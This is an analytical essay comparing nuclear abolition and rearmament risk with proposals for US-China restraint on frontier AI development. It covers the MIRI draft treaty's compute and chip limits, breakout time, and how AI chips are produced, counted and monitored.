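# Nuclear Abolition and Deep Mutual Restraint on Frontier AI: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

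## What are nuclear zero and deep mutual restraint on AI?

Nuclear abolition is the proposal that every state permanently give up its nuclear weapons. Its goal is nuclear zero, a world in which every state has eliminated its arsenal and other states can verify this. Some researchers now propose something comparable for artificial intelligence, in which the United States and China would halt or reverse the development of their most advanced AI and press everyone else to do the same. Deep mutual restraint means any arrangement of this sort, formal or tacit, in which rival powers hold frontier AI development well below what they could achieve. No such arrangement exists, and the world is not close to nuclear zero.

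Both ideas share a problem, which is that people can rebuild what they have dismantled. Rearmament means rebuilding nuclear weapons after zero, or barred AI capabilities after restraint. Breakout is a party's decision, open or secret, to rearm in breach of an agreement, and breakout time is the time from that decision to a usable weapon or a barred AI capability. It depends on the mobilisation base, meaning the people, plants, materials and knowledge a disarmed state could use to rearm. A state has latency if it does not possess the capability but has a good enough base to build it quickly. The strategist Thomas Schelling warned that latent powers in a disarmed world might race to rearm at the first crisis.

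Whether the others could stop such a race depends on the warning margin, which is breakout time minus the time they need to detect a breach and respond. If a state needs twelve months to rebuild a bomb, and its rivals need five months to notice and four to act, the margin is three months. If the state needs only eight months, the margin is minus one month, so the rivals' response comes a month too late.

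### What a bomb depends on

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons that split further nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. In practice, bomb-makers use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium as the fissile material, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Weapon-makers typically raise that share to around 90%, nowadays by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be chemically separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, specialised plants. The basic bomb designs date from 1945 and many physicists understand them, so a disarmed state would still know how to design a bomb but could not build one without fissile material.

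### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist. To make one, a developer needs chips, data and methods. The chips are specialised processors that do vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The computing power they supply for training or running AI is called compute. The data include text, computer code, images and problems with checkable answers. The methods cover everything from how to design the model to how to clean the data.

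A training run combines these. The developer starts with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Software feeds the network a piece of data, measures how wrong its output is (its guess at the next word, for example), and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this an enormous number of times. This long first phase is called pre-training. Shorter runs, called post-training, then adjust the same numbers so that the model follows instructions or reasons through harder problems. One arithmetic operation is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP.

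When training ends, the developer has a set of numbers called weights, which make up the finished model and fit in a file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work from it. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, and broadly the same chips can do both. This matters for any agreement because a data center that serves customers today could start training a new model tomorrow. What a developer can build depends not only on the number of chips but also on algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, which rises as methods improve.

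### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Deep mutual restraint could take many forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) makes a good reference case because it sets out specific terms in a draft treaty, with articles, definitions and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that AI far smarter than people would probably destroy humanity. The draft commits every party not to build artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close a given model is to that point, so the draft also bars the steps leading up to it.

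An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others later. It starts with these two because of their power, but it needs to extend further because rivals elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else did.

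The draft's central provisions limit training and chips. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP but under the bans | Prior approval, monitoring, and only methods from an approved list |
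| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together or networked | Only in monitored facilities |
| Running models that already exist | Continues |

The draft's limit of 10^24, a one followed by 24 zeros, is lower than it sounds. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about four times that figure and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five times. Neither was the largest model of its day, and the frontier has advanced since. The draft would therefore push new training runs back below a size that developers have already passed, rather than just freeze them at their current size.

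The chip limit is meant to make the training limit harder to evade. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and almost no private individual would own that many. At the chip's rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, sixteen of them would need two years of continuous running to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about four years at half that speed, which is common in practice. That delay makes a hidden run of that size in one small room unattractive. But the same chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in one or two weeks, so a small unregistered site could do medium-sized training that inspectors are supposed to see under the draft.

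Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips by checking sales records and electricity use and following up tips from insiders. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the monitored sites, at least until chips can reliably report their own use. The draft also halts some research, mainly work on better ways to train general AI models. It responds to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, but also allows the parties to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

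The MIRI draft would let people keep the AI they already have. Existing models would stay in service, and the draft makes an exception for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, but rejected it to keep the benefits of current AI. Nuclear zero, by contrast, removes the weapon itself. The MIRI draft would stop the next model, but the hardware running existing models could train a successor, so the mobilisation base for resuming development would be in daily commercial use.

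Leaving existing models alone also assumes that they are safe enough. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research, inference needs controls as well as training. Each stronger model that companies release before an agreement makes the assumption harder to defend.

The draft describes its numbers as best guesses. It acknowledges that the halt might have to last for decades, and that the agreement would cost industry money, forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It also says that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so it adds a staged version that begins with modest transparency measures.

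### Where governments stand in late 2026

The world is moving away from nuclear zero. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries with no limit on those forces for the first time in decades, and mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months passed without a successor to the treaty. Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, and the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kimball (2026) wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that all three powers are seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

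The leaders still sometimes talk about abolition. Before a three-way summit with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons. Trump said that a country needs only about ten, but also that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Both remarks appear in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The summit's joint statement promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but included no steps towards limits.

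The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, the first since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had held a first round by September, even as Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public. After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

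Trump's tone had softened by November, when he said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

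None of this limits what either country may build. Lonergan (2026) concludes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September arrangements don't restrain AI development, don't change the balance of AI power, and include no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals slightly more transparent to each other, and says they are not arms control. That still seems right after the November remarks about guardrails. A rule about humans in military decisions governs how armies use AI, so a country could follow it fully while training the most powerful model it can.

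### Why people compare the two fields

People in power often compare AI to nuclear technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested an AI body modelled on the American nuclear regulator. Trump and the US Department of Energy have instead taken the bomb programme as their model, repeatedly calling American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to the podcast Angry Planet.

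Many specialists think the comparison is misleading. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military devices, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rests mainly on this point, and calls AI policy built around the analogy "conceptually flawed". A roundtable of more than 60 specialists, written up in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), found the analogy informative but incomplete. Participants stressed that governments created nuclear weapons and have kept tight control of them, while private companies drive AI development for commercial reasons. They also thought the danger from nuclear weapons was fairly well understood, while that from AI was uncertain and still changing.

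Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their value does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategy has given AI researchers concepts such as deterrence. One proposal in the review adapts mutual assured destruction into a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Nuclear history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and some of the works in the review conclude that an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Because governments once debated such a plan, people can also discuss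 a wider range of AI policies without sounding absurd.

Hatz's defence works well for the narrower question of rearmament. Copying the IAEA for AI requires chips to resemble uranium in the ways that matter to an inspector, but understanding why strategists feared rearmament after abolition requires only a clear list of what that fear assumed, such as scarce material or slow rebuilding. Each assumption can then be checked against AI, and finding that one fails is as informative as finding that it holds.

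*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The parties to the MIRI draft are states, but in the United States the training runs belong to private companies. The specialists at the roundtable judged that Washington has only limited means of steering what those companies develop, so a president who signed the draft now would be promising restraint by firms that the government does not yet control.

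## Why do nuclear strategists fear rearmament after abolition?

By 2009, four American elder statesmen, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, had called for nuclear abolition in the Wall Street Journal, and that April Barack Obama committed the United States to the goal in a speech in Prague. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that hardly any advocates of abolition had explained why the world would be safer with no nuclear weapons than with a few. Strategists had spent half a century studying whether nuclear deterrence was stable, but almost nobody had studied whether a disarmed world would be. His own analysis is only a few pages long, and critics have been responding to it since.

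### The race to rearm

No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but within six years the United States had invented, built and used them, all during a war. A state that disarmed today could rebuild its weapons more easily, because they have already been invented and it would still have its physicists, its engineers and much of its industry. Schelling concluded that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible if it must also be a world without mobilisation bases.

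This makes it less clear what "having the bomb" means. Schelling had taken up that question in 1976, two years after India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. He compared India's bomb to Switzerland's army, saying that Switzerland doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In his view, other governments need to know how many weapons a country could produce, of what explosive power, and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India had already built some by 2009, so after disarming it might have needed a few weeks or less to rebuild.

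Abolition means every country would need longer to get a bomb, but some may still be able to rearm much faster than others. Suppose one country could have five bombs two months after deciding to build them, and its rival would need four months to build its first. If both started on the same day, the faster country would have bombs for two months while its rival had none.

Making fissile material is usually the slowest part of building a bomb, so a country that had hidden some could rearm sooner than its rivals. Schelling thought hiding it would be easy. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would shield it from radiation detectors. Only an informer might give it away. He believed that a responsible government would make sure it had such material for an emergency, or at the very least would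 have to assume that other responsible governments had done so. The weaker claim is enough for his argument, even if nobody cheats. An honest government can't prove that it has hidden no plutonium, so its rivals have to plan as if it might have.

If a war broke out, or a crisis seemed likely to become one, each government would expect the others to start building nuclear weapons, so it would start too. The first to finish would have a brief monopoly and good reasons to use it. It might bomb its enemies' weapons plants while it went on building, threaten to do so unless they let in its inspectors or saboteurs, or strike at the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. Schelling noted that all of this would be in the interest of self-defence. Governments would expect it and prepare, with plans to rebuild at a moment's notice, regular drills and lists of foreign nuclear sites to hit. Every crisis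 would then be a nuclear crisis, making for "a nervous world".

The usual historical comparison is with 1914. Christopher Ford, a former American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, sets it out in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) while reviewing such arguments. Germany's war plan depended on winning major victories before Russia's larger, slower army was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany felt it couldn't wait, so a decision to mobilise became in effect a decision for war.

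In a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), Schelling argued that an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it, and that enemies can cooperate to reduce it without trusting each other. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack reduce this danger, because a country that can hit back later has no need to hurry. A disarmed country has only laboratories, plants and stores of material, and if a rival destroys those, it can't hit back with nuclear weapons.

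In the same year, the strategist Herman Kahn, whose work Ford discusses at length, made the related point that the closer the world gets to zero weapons, the smaller the violation that can destabilize it. Ten hidden bombs, for example, hardly matter against a rival that has a thousand but could be decisive against one that has none.

Schelling very tentatively suggested one way out. Governments in a crisis could sign a crash "rearmament agreement", under which every side built a small arsenal just big enough to deter an attack. The inspectors who had been verifying disarmament would verify the build-up. Nobody would win the race because everyone would finish together. This fits his view from 1960 that an arms agreement rests mainly on each side's expectation that the other will abstain only as long as it does. His example was a pause in nuclear testing that the powers were observing without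 any signed text. But joint rearmament would require enemies to agree on numbers and dates on the brink of war, while each was wondering whether to get ahead. They could settle the terms years earlier, but then the treaty banning the weapons would have to include a plan for rebuilding them.

Schelling still thought drastic arms cuts made sense. He objected only to the final step to zero, partly because relations among the nuclear powers were quiet in 2009 and he saw no arms race coming. That reason is weaker now, because the alternative to zero is a world in which three large powers are upgrading their arsenals under no treaty limits.

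### Could a state really hide the material?

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, took on the refrigerator. Alex Bollfrass, who was working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, went through the ways a state could cheat. It could divert material from civilian plants, but inspectors would be watching those closely and would notice at once. It could build a secret plant, but he argued that the United States and others had known about every covert weapons programme so far, including those of South Africa, Israel and Pakistan. (That record can't include a programme that nobody has found.)

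A state could also keep back old fissile material, as Schelling imagined. Only the nine countries that already hold enough uninspected material for a bomb could do this. Seven of them have made so little that inspectors could verify their declarations with great certainty. The United States and Russia made so much during the Cold War that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs' worth in doubt, and Bollfrass conceded that either could presumably hide enough for several dozen.

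Time could narrow that gap. Bollfrass quotes a 1996 proposal by the arms control scholar Steve Fetter that governments exchange records of their stockpiles long before they negotiate abolition. A country with thousands of warheads and no commitment to give them up has little reason to falsify its records. Lying is also risky, because a rival can compare the records with old satellite images of warheads leaving a particular site on a particular day, and the country doesn't know which images the rival has. But the method depends on starting early, and the end of New START makes that less likely.

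Other critics have objected that no government would simply put a bomb's worth of plutonium in a well. It would want guards and fences to keep thieves out. If it wanted to use the material quickly, it would also need a team of specialists who regularly practised building bombs. All of this leaves traces, and inspectors in a disarmed world would have much wider powers to look for them than the IAEA has today, because no nuclear power would have disarmed otherwise.

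Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, reasons similarly about governments. The great powers would have disarmed only after improving their relations, arranging a swift conventional military response to any violation, and concluding that a few nuclear weapons are not much use. He supports the last point with the American Civil War, in which the Union army burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. He concludes that destroying cities, which nuclear weapons do well, doesn't win wars. This answers only part of Schelling's case, because the first state to rearm in his scenario aims largely at its rivals' weapons plants, and a few bombs are well suited to destroying a small number of plants.

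The claim about better relations is more convincing, since governments as suspicious as the ones in Schelling's scenario would probably never have disarmed. But relations good enough for signing a treaty can deteriorate later. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, report on a project about the route to very low numbers that began in early 2014. By the time it ended, Russia had annexed Crimea and China had become more assertive, and they concluded that any workable scheme has to survive these and other such shocks. They want relationships in which a disturbance sets off reactions that restore the balance. A rearmament race would instead make the disturbance worse, because each country's response would alarm the others.

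Reppy and Kelleher also criticise the theory behind much deterrence writing, which tends to assume that leaders behave rationally in a crisis. Real leaders discount evidence they dislike and let emotions affect their decisions. It is hard to say which side of the argument this helps, because such leaders might ignore the logic of striking first, or they might panic sooner.

For most countries, then, hiding a useful stock looks harder than Schelling thought. But his point about suspicion still holds, because the two countries with the largest margin of error are also two of the most powerful.

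### Could the ability to rebuild keep the peace?

Some people have concluded instead that if every country can rebuild its nuclear weapons, perhaps none gains much by doing so first. The idea dates from 1946, when the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the forerunner of the Baruch Plan, proposed that a new international body spread its nuclear plants among several countries. The body couldn't have defended a plant against the army of the country where it stood. But if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and the first would have gained nothing.

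The journalist Jonathan Schell turned this into a plan for abolition in his 1984 book *The Abolition*, and called it weaponless deterrence. Countries would dismantle their weapons, but the treaty would let them keep materials, plants and trained workers ready to rebuild within weeks. A state considering breakout would know that its monopoly could last only weeks. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He also wanted the treaty to allow missile defences, so that any small, untested force built illegally would face large, well-tested defences.

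Ford calls the idea countervailing reconstitution, meaning that a state deliberately keeps the capacity to make nuclear weapons so that it can respond to another state's breakout. Parts of it are already American policy. The Bush administration, in which he served, planned to rely more on factories that could produce new warheads and less on spare warheads in storage, and the Obama administration continued in that direction. Ford also collects many doubts about whether the logic would still work if no state had nuclear weapons.

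The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that a factory can't deter anyone and that only the weapons it produces can. The factory also has to survive an attack. A missile submarine on patrol is very hard to destroy, but a dismantled arsenal depends on warhead stores, assembly halls, missiles, ports and communications, and an attacker who disables any one of these can stop rearmament. Two American scientists, Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, suggest burying the plants deep underground, but Ford points out that this may protect the pieces without protecting the connections between them. Inspections add to the problem because inspectors have to know where a plant is to check that nobody is making weapons there, and a rival's target planners can then know too.

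Rival countries would also need to rebuild at similar speeds. Russia keeps remaking its warheads while the United States mostly maintains old ones, so Russia can probably produce far more plutonium cores each year. Disarmed states would have reason to compete to rebuild faster, by designing warheads for quick assembly and making components in advance. Ford can't see how a treaty could hold them all to the same pace. Their crews would also need practice to make accidents with real weapons less likely, but a drill can look a lot like breakout to outsiders.

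Even a fast and well-protected capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons would not deter every country from rearming. A country that fears a neighbour's much stronger army may prefer that both have nuclear weapons than that neither does, so the threat that others will rearm in response would do little to deter it. Ford noted that writers on the subject had paid this problem little attention.

Ford also reports a different objection from Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control. Müller argues that permanent readiness to rearm would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing full abolition, so he would accept it only as an interim stage. Ford is more accepting of it, because industrial countries with nuclear power have some capacity to build bombs whether they plan to or not. A 1997 estimate put the number of technically capable countries at perhaps 40. Something like weaponless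 deterrence would therefore exist under any abolition treaty, and maintaining it deliberately may be the least bad option.

Schelling and Schell describe much the same world, in which several disarmed rivals could each have a bomb within weeks. They disagree about what a country would do when it heard that a rival had started building one. If the country could start late and still finish, it would have time to check the report, and its rival would gain little from breakout. But if the first enemy bombs would destroy its plants, it would have to start at the first rumour. The doubts about how quickly countries could rearm and whether their plants would survive suggest that many would be in the second position.

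### Fuel plants and bomb-makers after zero

Whether or not states deliberately stay ready to rearm, abolition would leave them with a nuclear power industry and people who know how to build bombs. George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace support abolition but discuss both problems frankly in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and the centrifuges that make it can also enrich uranium for bombs. The IAEA aims to detect missing material in about the time a state would need to turn it into a weapon. It estimates that time at a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium, but Perkovich and Acton think both estimates may be much too long. If a state can build a weapon in a month and detection takes just as long, other states have no time to respond before the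 weapon is ready.

Governments then have to act, and they are much slower than the inspectors. The world learned about Iran's secret enrichment programme in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not pass its first sanctions resolution until December 2006, and Iran had still not complied by July 2008. More frequent inspections would do little to shorten such delays. Perkovich and Acton expect that the Council would move faster if zero were the universal rule and inspectors caught a state diverting material, but even a decision within days could come too late. Automatic penalties would save time, but Perkovich and Acton doubt that powerful states would agree to them. Today's nuclear powers tolerate these weaknesses partly because they feel that their own weapons protect them if another state cheats, and they would lose that protection after abolition.

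Governments could make rearmament harder by keeping the most dangerous plants out of national control. They could guarantee fuel supplies to countries that give up making their own, put the plants under international ownership, or shut down the most sensitive activities altogether. But when Perkovich and Acton wrote, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and South Africa had already rejected binding limits on who may make fuel, and many countries without nuclear weapons were reluctant to accept new rules while others kept theirs.

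Expertise is harder to control than centrifuges. No government can erase what its former weapon designers know without gross violations of human rights. Governments can monitor what the designers publish, and states could make it an international crime to help a country rearm and require citizens to report any attempt. Closer surveillance would conflict with the designers' right to privacy.

Some of the knowledge may fade by itself, however. Perkovich and Acton cite the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who stress the role of tacit knowledge in making nuclear weapons, meaning skill that people learn on the job and can't fully write down. Even with computer-controlled tools, for example, only a highly skilled machinist can make parts good enough for a weapon. If a generation of these machinists died without training successors, their country would have to rediscover part of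 the craft, and its breakout time would grow.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could fade after abolition, but only if the bomb-makers retire and nobody replaces them. That is hard to combine with Schell's plan for weaponless deterrence, which needs bomb-makers who stay in practice. Perkovich and Acton expect the former nuclear powers to choose to stay ready to rearm, at least for a time. Weapons laboratories would lobby for this readiness, and opposition parties would attack any government that gave up its last weapons without it. South Africa, the only country to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret, without a public debate. Once one power insisted on staying ready, the others would do the same or refuse to finish disarming.

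### What the nuclear debate takes for granted

The argument over rearmament after abolition depends on seven premises about bombs and the people who build them. The following sections examine whether each one holds for AI.

1. The weapon needs a scarce physical input. Every bomb needs fissile material, so inspectors know what to look for. Even a secret stock is worth hiding only because making more is slow.
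2. The technical requirements stay fixed. A bomb still needs the same kinds of material as in 1945, so a ban on making them doesn't go out of date. Perkovich and Acton do worry that laser enrichment could one day make secret production easier, but they see this as a long-term danger.
3. Weapons can be dismantled. Once inspectors have watched a warhead come apart, its owner has to build another one to replace it, and a blueprint is not enough.
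4. The civilian industry has limited value. Nuclear power matters a good deal to some countries, but governments can at least discuss closing its most dangerous plants or handing them to an international body without threatening the whole economy.
5. States run the weapons work. The government that signs the treaty also controls the laboratories and plants, so it can shut them down.
6. The warning time is knowable. Experts disagree about how many weeks or months a given country would need, but they know which steps it would have to take.
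7. The first to rearm wins a large prize. Schelling's race starts only if a short monopoly lets its holder coerce or disarm its rivals, and this is the premise that Bollfrass attacks most directly.

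## Can AI chips be controlled the way fissile material is?

People who want to govern AI through its hardware often take nuclear inspection as their model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) urges governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It argues that both are hard to make, and that the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the comparison in more detail. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, while chip factories and data centers turn raw materials into AI models, some harmless and some possibly harmful. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor.

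Sastry and colleagues also point out that uranium is the material being processed, whereas a chip does the processing, and what it processes is data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. Chips can also be reused. A bomb destroys its plutonium when it explodes, but a chip that has finished one training run can start another the same day.

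| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for one bomb | 1,000 H100s for a month (10^24 FLOP) or 100,000 for a month (10^26 FLOP) |
| Physical signs | Radiation, which shielding can block | Power use and heat, but only while running |
| Producers | Several countries, with 6 to 59 suppliers for each type of controlled equipment | One or a few companies at each critical step |
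| World stock | Roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | Very roughly 44 million H100-equivalents |
| Shelf life | Decades at least | Years in heavy use, uncertain in storage |
| After use | Gone | Ready for the next run |

### A bomb's worth of plutonium and a month of computing

The IAEA's figures of 8 and 25 kilograms are its "significant quantities", the approximate amounts at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. They allow for losses during manufacture, and a skilled weapons laboratory can make a bomb with less. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about 400 cubic centimetres, slightly more than a soft-drink can, so it would easily fit in Schelling's freezer.

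An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 40% of that speed is a more realistic average. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, equivalent to 1,000 chips for a month or 16 chips for five years. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

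| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

AI servers are much bulkier than a can of plutonium. A standard server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms, so 1,000 chips in such servers weigh about 16 tonnes. At 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a cluster of 100,000 chips would weigh 1,600 tonnes, cost about $3 billion and draw around 130 megawatts. That demand wouldn't always show up on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state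 might power a hidden site itself.

Both plutonium and AI chips are easy to hide in storage, and chips are harder for border guards to find because they aren't radioactive. Plutonium needs no electricity, and the work of turning it into a bomb can wait until the last few weeks. Chips are harder to hide in use because they need power and cooling for as long as the training run lasts. However, an AI company doesn't need to possess the chips, whereas a bomb-maker must have the plutonium. The company can rent a data center in another country and train a model there over the internet.

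Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four set a compute limit above which training would be illegal. Those limits differed by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10^27 FLOP. The right limit, whatever it is, also falls as training methods improve.

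### Who makes the chips?

Nvidia designs most AI chips, though other companies, including Google, AMD and Huawei, design their own. A factory called a fab then builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc, using light to print each pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with it. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the world's most advanced processors.

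A processor needs very fast memory beside it to be much use for AI. This memory comes in stacks of chips known as high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A final step, advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor closely enough for data to move between them very quickly. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative with comparable scale or quality.

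Inspectors would have very few places to watch. They could record each new chip when it left the plant and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient to control new chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, because only a handful of plants matter. Thieves might still take chips in transit, which is more worrying if a small number of chips is enough for a dangerous training run.

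Fabs that make frontier AI chips are harder to hide than uranium enrichment plants. A country can hide a centrifuge plant, as Iran did until 2002, and dozens of companies make some of the equipment. A fab capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true in the coming years. They add that if smaller or simpler fabs ever became good enough for a violation, small hidden data centers would already be a worse problem.

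### How many chips exist, and where?

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. By the IAEA's quantities, that is enough plutonium for about 69,000 bombs, and enough uranium for another 45,000 if it averages 90% uranium-235. Most of the plutonium comes from civilian reactor fuel, but the United States and Russia own most of the material made for weapons.

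Estimates for chips come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a later Epoch count of just over 60 very large data centers, running or under construction in July 2026. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of around 44 million. That exceeds the 20.2 million physical chips partly because newer chips are much faster than an H100.

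The total is also growing fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. At either rate, most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. An agreement signed a year later would have to cover two to three times as much.

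The United States has 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 and 78% of what was acquired in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's October figures, as reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 10% of the compute but 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch worked this out largely from customs records, which it could do because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

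The Chinese figure is uncertain. Eighteen percent of 20.2 million would be 3.6 million chips, but the dataset that Koopmanschap and Barten use attributes only 1.12 million to China. The two counts may well cover different dates and types of chip. Still, the difference of about 2.5 million chips shows how little outsiders can establish from public data, and an inspector would need to resolve it before trusting any Chinese declaration.

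China also makes its own AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are individually weaker and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but probably not to catch up, since American export controls restrict what it most needs in order to expand.

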